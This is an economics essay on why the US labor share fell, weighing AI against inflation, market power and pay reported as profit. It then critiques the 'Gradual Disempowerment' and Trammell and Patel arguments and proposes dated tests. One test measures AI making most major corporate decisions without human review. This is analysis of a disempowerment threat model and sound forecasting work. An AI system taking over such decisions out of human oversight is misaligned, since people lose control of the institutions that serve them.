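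AI could lower labor's share without replacing any workers. Suppose a company that designs AI chips pays 10% of its income to employees, while the rest of the economy pays 54%. If the company grows from 1% to 2% of the economy, the overall labor share falls by 0.4 points, nearly half of last year's drop. Popular Information reports that corporate profits rose by 9%, or $401 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. Some of that increase may come from the AI investment boom, but profits from selling chips are not evidence that the chips have made workers unnecessary.

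The economist Jared Bernstein, writing as econjared in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, also attributes the fall in labor's share to war-related inflation that has outpaced wages and to workers' weak bargaining power. If a war raises the price of oil, for example, American oil producers earn more per barrel without hiring anyone, and labor's share falls. Labor productivity grew by 2.1% over the year, close to its long-run average, while the price of business output rose by about 4%. If AI were rapidly replacing workers, productivity would probably be growing faster. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks even the recent productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*).

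Bernstein also cites a new estimate by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that about a third of the fall in the corporate labor share since 2000 comes from owners reporting pay as profit. That affects the long decline more than the latest year. Economists are still working out how much of the fall since the pandemic is due to technology and how much to market power, the subject of the Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026).

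AI may have contributed to the latest drop in the labor share, but there is little sign that it did so mainly by displacing workers. This is weak evidence about the next decade, since AI is improving quickly and companies take time to reorganize around it.

### When a missing condition excuses a failed forecast

The claim that AI will cut labor's share once it can do most work implies little about periods before AI had that ability. The stable labor share from 1900 to 1980 therefore doesn't count against the claim, and for the same reason the fall between 2000 and 2017 doesn't count in its favor.

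Past changes can still support part of the argument if they worked in a similar way. Automation is the closest match, and Bergholt and colleagues attribute most of the American decline after 2000 to it. Offshoring is a poor match because it replaces workers with other workers. Higher profits at dominant firms need not reduce the demand for human work much. Each of these can lower labor's share, so we cannot tell from the fall alone which of them caused it, or whether people are becoming less necessary.

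Past automation also gives reason for caution about predictions that AI will replace labor. After machines took over weaving and arithmetic, new tasks for people appeared, although Acemoglu and Restrepo found that these made up for less of the loss after 1987 than before. Kulveit and colleagues respond that AI could do the new tasks too. Their argument depends on this premise, which needs its own evidence, such as how quickly AI takes over occupations that didn't exist a few years earlier.

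Optimists who point out that societies have reversed concentration before face a similar problem, because many of those reversals depended on people being needed as soldiers or workers. Scheve and Stasavage think mass conscription persuaded voters to tax the rich, and unions could raise wages because strikes stopped factories. An army of drones would not create the same case for taxing wealth, and a strike would not stop an automated factory. The twentieth-century equalization is therefore good evidence against claim 6, that concentration doesn't correct itself, in economies that need workers, but much weaker evidence in economies that don't.

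### Tests to state in advance

Neither *Gradual Disempowerment* nor Trammell and Patel's essay gives a date by which its forecast should come true, a problem shared by Ricardo's and Marx's predictions. The tests below add dates and thresholds. These are all new proposals, as are the signs of the mechanism and the results that would count against each claim. The last column gives the source of each underlying idea.

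| Measure | Threshold and date | Sign of the mechanism | Result against the claim | Origin of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net labor share of US nonfinancial corporations | Below 60% on average in 2034–2036, compared with 66.9% in 2025 | Spending on AI and equipment replaces payroll, and pure profit explains less than half of the fall | Stays above 64% although AI does most of the tasks people were paid for in 2025 | Kulveit and colleagues list labor share as a measure |
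| Labor's share of the cost of making computers, robots and power equipment, including suppliers | Halves between 2025 and 2040 | Production of this equipment speeds up without more workers | Falls by less than a tenth although factories use ten times as many robots | Forethought describes Trammell discussing how to measure self-replicating capital |
| Major decisions at large companies that AI makes without human review | More than half by 2035 | Companies that keep human review lose customers to those that don't | Companies that keep human review hold their market share for ten years | Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's part in corporate decisions |
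| Health and school spending as a share of government revenue | Falls by a tenth within ten years of taxes on pay dropping by half as a share of revenue | Cuts follow the loss of tax revenue from workers and are larger than in similar countries that still rely on it | No difference between the two groups of countries | Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments neglect people they don't need |

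Under the first test, a high labor share counts against the claim only after AI has taken over most existing tasks, because labor's share could rise before it falls. Suppose AI makes nine of the ten steps in building a house almost free, but the tenth still needs an electrician. Most of the cost of the house might then be the electrician's pay. Trammell and Patel accept that labor's share could increase while people remain a bottleneck, and Kulveit and colleagues illustrate a scenario in which wages grow before collapsing. A high labor share in 2030 would therefore be poor evidence that people were safe from disempowerment.

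If AI still does only a small share of paid work in 2036, the first test cannot refute the claim about what happens once AI does most of that work. But anyone who predicted that AI would do most paid work by then will have been wrong, and should be less confident in their next date, not just choose a later one.

The fourth test would be the hardest to run. Governments may cut health spending because AI has made medicine cheaper, so researchers would also need to check whether people's health and access to care had worsened. The test is still worth preparing because the first two could succeed in a country whose citizens own the machines and control the government. Such a country would have a tiny labor share, but its people would have kept their influence.
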